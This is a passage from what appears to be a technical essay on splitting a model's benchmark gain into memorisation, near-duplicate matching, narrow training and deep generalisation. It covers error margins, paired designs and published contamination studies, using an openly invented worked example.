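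To split the 14 points, the evaluator searches both models' training data for semantic duplicates, then trains smaller models with and without the duplicates found only in the new model's data. Suppose these duplicates add between 4 and 9 points on fresh items, depending on the training run and on how broadly the evaluator defines a duplicate. Narrow training then accounts for the rest of the 14 points, from 5 if duplicates add 9 to 10 if they add 4. This assumes that the smaller models respond to duplicates as the new model did, and that equal practice removed the whole benefit of the duplicates. Any benefit that remained after the practice is still included in the 10-point lead.

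That lead could be deep generalisation or an advantage that the practice failed to remove. On the control benchmark, which tests the same skill, the new model leads by 7 points after equal practice for that benchmark. The evaluator therefore puts deep generalisation at 7 to 10 points and leaves up to 3 unassigned. This treats a point on the control as equal to a point on the public benchmark, which is reasonable only if the two tests are about equally hard and their scores respond to ability in the same way. Even 7 would be too high if the developer had also prepared the new model for the control and the evaluator's practice didn't make up for it, which only tests on unfamiliar problems would reveal.

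| Part | Points | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 6 | 20% |
| Near-duplicate matching | 4 to 9 | 13% to 30% |
| Narrow training gain | 5 to 10 | 17% to 33% |
| Deep generalisation | 7 to 10 | 23% to 33% |
| Unassigned | 0 to 3 | 0% to 10% |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about the assumptions. They don't include sampling error, which is larger.

### Sampling error

The standard error of a score p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). The memorisation estimate combines four scores, and each adds its own error. With 500 items in each set, the 95% margin is:

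1.96 × √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 500] = 8.1 points

The interval therefore runs from −2 to 14 points, so memorisation may account for none of the new model's 30-point gain or almost half of it. By the same calculation, the margin of error is 8 points for the 14 points that disappeared with practice, and 6 points for the 7-point lead on the control, if the control also has 500 items.

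These errors are linked, because two of the subtractions use the fresh gain of 24 points. If chance makes that gain 3 points too low, the memorisation estimate rises by 3 and the combined estimate for near-duplicates and narrow training falls by 3.

The calculation above ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between the models on each question and then the standard error of those differences. If both models find the same questions hard, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out:

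variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Pairing helps most if the new model solves everything the old one solved and more, in which case the margin falls from 8.1 to 5.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's own score. By that rule of thumb, the margin here is about 6 points.

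Sampling more answers per question also helps, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang found that when two models answer the same MATH-500 questions, this variation usually adds more than twice as much standard error to the difference between their scores as the choice of questions does. If the same were true here, averaging ten answers per question would reduce the margin from 6 points to about 3. The reduction would probably be smaller for two models 30 points apart, because the difference between them is likely to vary more from question to question.

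Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor substitute for averaging repeated runs. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, and repeating the test no longer helps.

The table shows how the design changes the margin on the 6-point estimate. The paired figures use Wang's rule of thumb.

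| Design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 500 items in each set, unpaired | ±8.1 points |
| 500 items in each set, paired | about ±6 |
| 2,000 items in each set, unpaired | ±4.1 |
| 2,000 items in each set, paired | about ±3 |
| 500 public items and unlimited fresh ones, paired | about ±4 |

The last row matters because an evaluator can write more fresh items but can't enlarge a public benchmark. The evaluator can work around this limit by writing each fresh item as a variant of a public one, which also pairs the two sets. But a very close variant may be a semantic duplicate of an item the model has seen, so the comparison would miss some near-duplicate matching.

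All these figures assume that the questions are independent. When several share a passage or a template, 500 questions contain less information than 500 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. Other sources of error are also easy to miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true unpaired margin would be 14 to 20 points.

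When a study tests many models, one may also appear to have memorised problems by chance. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems that require constructive proofs, compared models' scores on the original problems and on reworded versions. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points higher on the originals, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. The difference was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the 12 models tested.

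### What each level of access allows

Few evaluators have everything the example requires. In the table, each level of access includes the ones above it.

| Access | What an evaluator can estimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Memorisation, from public and fresh items; gains on control benchmarks and unfamiliar problems | How much of the fresh gain came from preparation for the test |
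| Weights | The probability the model gives to test items; near-duplicate matching and narrow training combined, from equal practice | How to divide that combined figure |
| Training corpus | The number of exact and semantic duplicates; separate gains on items with and without them | How many points the duplicates caused |
| Retraining | The effect of adding or removing duplicates or practice | Whether the effect is the same in the full-size model |

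Outsiders testing a commercial model can usually see only its answers. In the example, they could report 6 points of memorisation and 24 points of everything else, and use the control benchmark to judge how much of the 24 carried over. They couldn't separate the gain due to near-duplicates from the gain due to narrow training.

Retraining provides the strongest evidence about causes. Zihan Chen and colleagues used it to compare reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions with reinforcement learning on its test questions. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used it to measure the effect of leaked answers. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a key and four possible values. Only a private list showed which value belonged to each key, so a model that hadn't seen the list could only guess.

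For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task was therefore leaked to one adapter and not the other, so the leaked and clean items didn't differ in difficulty. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. It still helped after Singh reworded the tasks or changed the names and structure of their data.

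The 95% margin on the largest effect was only 0.8 points, a tenth of the margin in the invented example. Singh kept it small by comparing the two adapters on the same 1,024 tasks and taking 16 answers to each. But the margin doesn't include variation between training runs, because Singh trained each adapter once. The size of the effect also depends on the design, which repeated each training record 32 times, so an evaluator can't simply subtract 3 to 11 points from another model's score.

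### Errors that shift points between the parts

Some mistakes bias the shares in a predictable direction, and more items won't correct them.

| Error | Effect on the shares |
|---|---|
| Counting overlap twice | Deep generalisation too low |
| A control benchmark near chance | Deep generalisation too low |
| Practised scores near the ceiling | Deep generalisation too low, narrow training too high |
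| A fresh set that is harder than the public one | Memorisation too high |
| Applying effects from small models to large ones | Either direction |

An evaluator can easily count overlap twice when the estimates come from separate studies. In the example, practice removes 14 points, which already include the 4 to 9 from near-duplicates. Subtracting both figures from the fresh gain of 24 leaves 1 to 6 points for deep generalisation instead of 10. Adding up the losses from removing each ingredient separately overstates deep generalisation, because the sum leaves out the overlap.

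If a model scores near chance on a control benchmark, a real improvement may not show up in its score. Olmo 3's near-chance score on TrueDetective had a standard error of more than 3 points, so a gain of several points could have gone unnoticed. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control on which the model scores well above chance. The same problem affects chess. Without extended reasoning, the models that Pleiss and colleagues tested played unfamiliar positions about as badly as a program choosing legal moves at random, and a model can improve considerably before its score rises above that level.

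As scores approach 100%, one model's lead over another shrinks even if the difference in ability stays the same. In the example, practice raises the two scores from 48% and 72% to 66% and 76%. The remaining lead is 42% of the original in percentage points and 48% in logits, so the ceiling has little effect. It would have a much larger effect if practice had raised both models above 90%. On the public items, memorisation can't raise a score above 100%, so the evaluator will underestimate memorisation when scores are near that limit.

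A fresh set that is even slightly too hard makes memorisation look larger than it is. If 4% of the fresh items were faulty and neither model could solve them, the true fresh gain would be 25 points and memorisation only 5. The old model's 2-point drop on the fresh items is a hint of this, since it would disappear without the faulty items.

It is hard to predict how an effect will change with model size. In Singh's results, seeing the answers helped a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model more than a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on database queries (10.7 points against 3.2), but less on Python tasks (4.3 against 7.2).

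### Published splits of real scores and gains

*ConStat* comes closest to splitting a gain into several parts. It separately estimates a model's excess over reworded items, new items of the same kind and a different benchmark. On 61 models that *ConStat* deliberately contaminated, its estimates for new items closely matched the true effects. Among 20 well-known models, it found no significant excess over reworded items, but it found five excesses of 3 to 8 points over new items.

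Adding up the three excesses would count some points more than once. A memorised answer that fails on a reworded question will usually also fail on a new question and on another benchmark, so it contributes to all three. Subtracting each excess from the next avoids this. In May 2024, the top three models of their size on a public leaderboard had an excess on GSM8k of about 7 points over new items in the same style and more than 10 over a different mathematics benchmark. So about 7 points carried over to neither the new items nor the other benchmark, and at least another 3 carried over only to the new items.

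Those last points may not all come from narrow training. On the other benchmark, MathQA, the models had to choose an option immediately, while on GSM8k they could write out their working. This difference is probably why Phi-2's excess over MathQA was 39 points. To split a gain rather than a single score, an evaluator would also have to run the method on the older model.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, split reinforcement learning gains into two parts, one from giving more correct answers and the other from writing answers where the grading program looks. Base models often write "the answer is B" in ordinary text instead of in a box. Lyu graded the outputs of four 7-billion-parameter models, from before and after training on mathematics, on multiple-choice tests of other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with the usual grading programs but only 4.0 points with a program that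 accepted answers in either form, so 82% of the gain came from the format. When Lyu had language models read a sample of the responses instead, the share was 77%.

In the invented example, equal practice would teach the old model to box its answers, so the 14 points would include a format gain. But an evaluator can remove that gain earlier by regrading both models' stored answers with a fairer program. This doesn't require access to the weights. Lyu's result also shows that it is risky to generalise from small models. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, only 2% of the gain came from the format, with an interval from −19% to 20%. Its base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

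*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) divides newly solved problems by whether the model could solve them within 16 attempts before training. Most of the progress was on problems it could already solve within 16 attempts. The rest aren't necessarily evidence of a new ability, because a model can fail all 16 by chance. This division also doesn't match the four parts, since greater reliability can come from narrow practice or from a general improvement.

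*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides an upper bound on how much leaked test items raise benchmark scores. After answering a question, some base models continued by writing out other test questions and their answers word for word. The study marked every item leaked this way as wrong and recalculated the scores. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, this lowered four models' scores by between 1.3 and 16.6 points. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base lost the most and fell from first place to last.

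Counting every leaked item as wrong may greatly overstate the effect of leaks, because a model can often solve a leaked item anyway. This method cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, since 80% of the items had leaked. ERNIE therefore solved about 92% of the leaked items and 86% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard and the model had seen only the leaked ones, the leaks would have added about 5 points, not 74. But a model that can recite 80% of a test has probably seen the rest too, which would make 5 points an underestimate. The estimate can't be narrowed further because nobody has retrained the model without the test.

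### The guess of equal shares

If Leech's guess of four equal shares applied to the four parts defined here, each part would account for 7.5 points of the 30-point gain. Every range in the invented example includes 7.5 once we allow for the sampling error on memorisation. This isn't evidence for the guess, because the figures are invented, but it shows that even an evaluator with full access to both models could fail to rule it out.

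Measurements suggest that the shares vary too much between benchmarks for one set of percentages to fit them all. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same practice, the newer models' lead shrank by 97% on GSM8K, by a third on MMLU Pro and by about a fifth on the hardest MATH problems. Some of this variation arises because the practice matched some tests better than others. In Wang and Heckel's comparison, the average lead almost disappeared.

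These percentages can't be averaged into a measured total because the studies made different comparisons. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models at equal compute, while Wang and Heckel compared each model with its own base version, and neither study separated near-duplicates from narrow training. Leech's original guess of 25% and revised guess of 20% differ by only 1.5 points on a 30-point gain. A direct test would need about 8,000 items in each set, even with paired answers, to reduce the margin of error on the memorisation estimate to 1.5 points.
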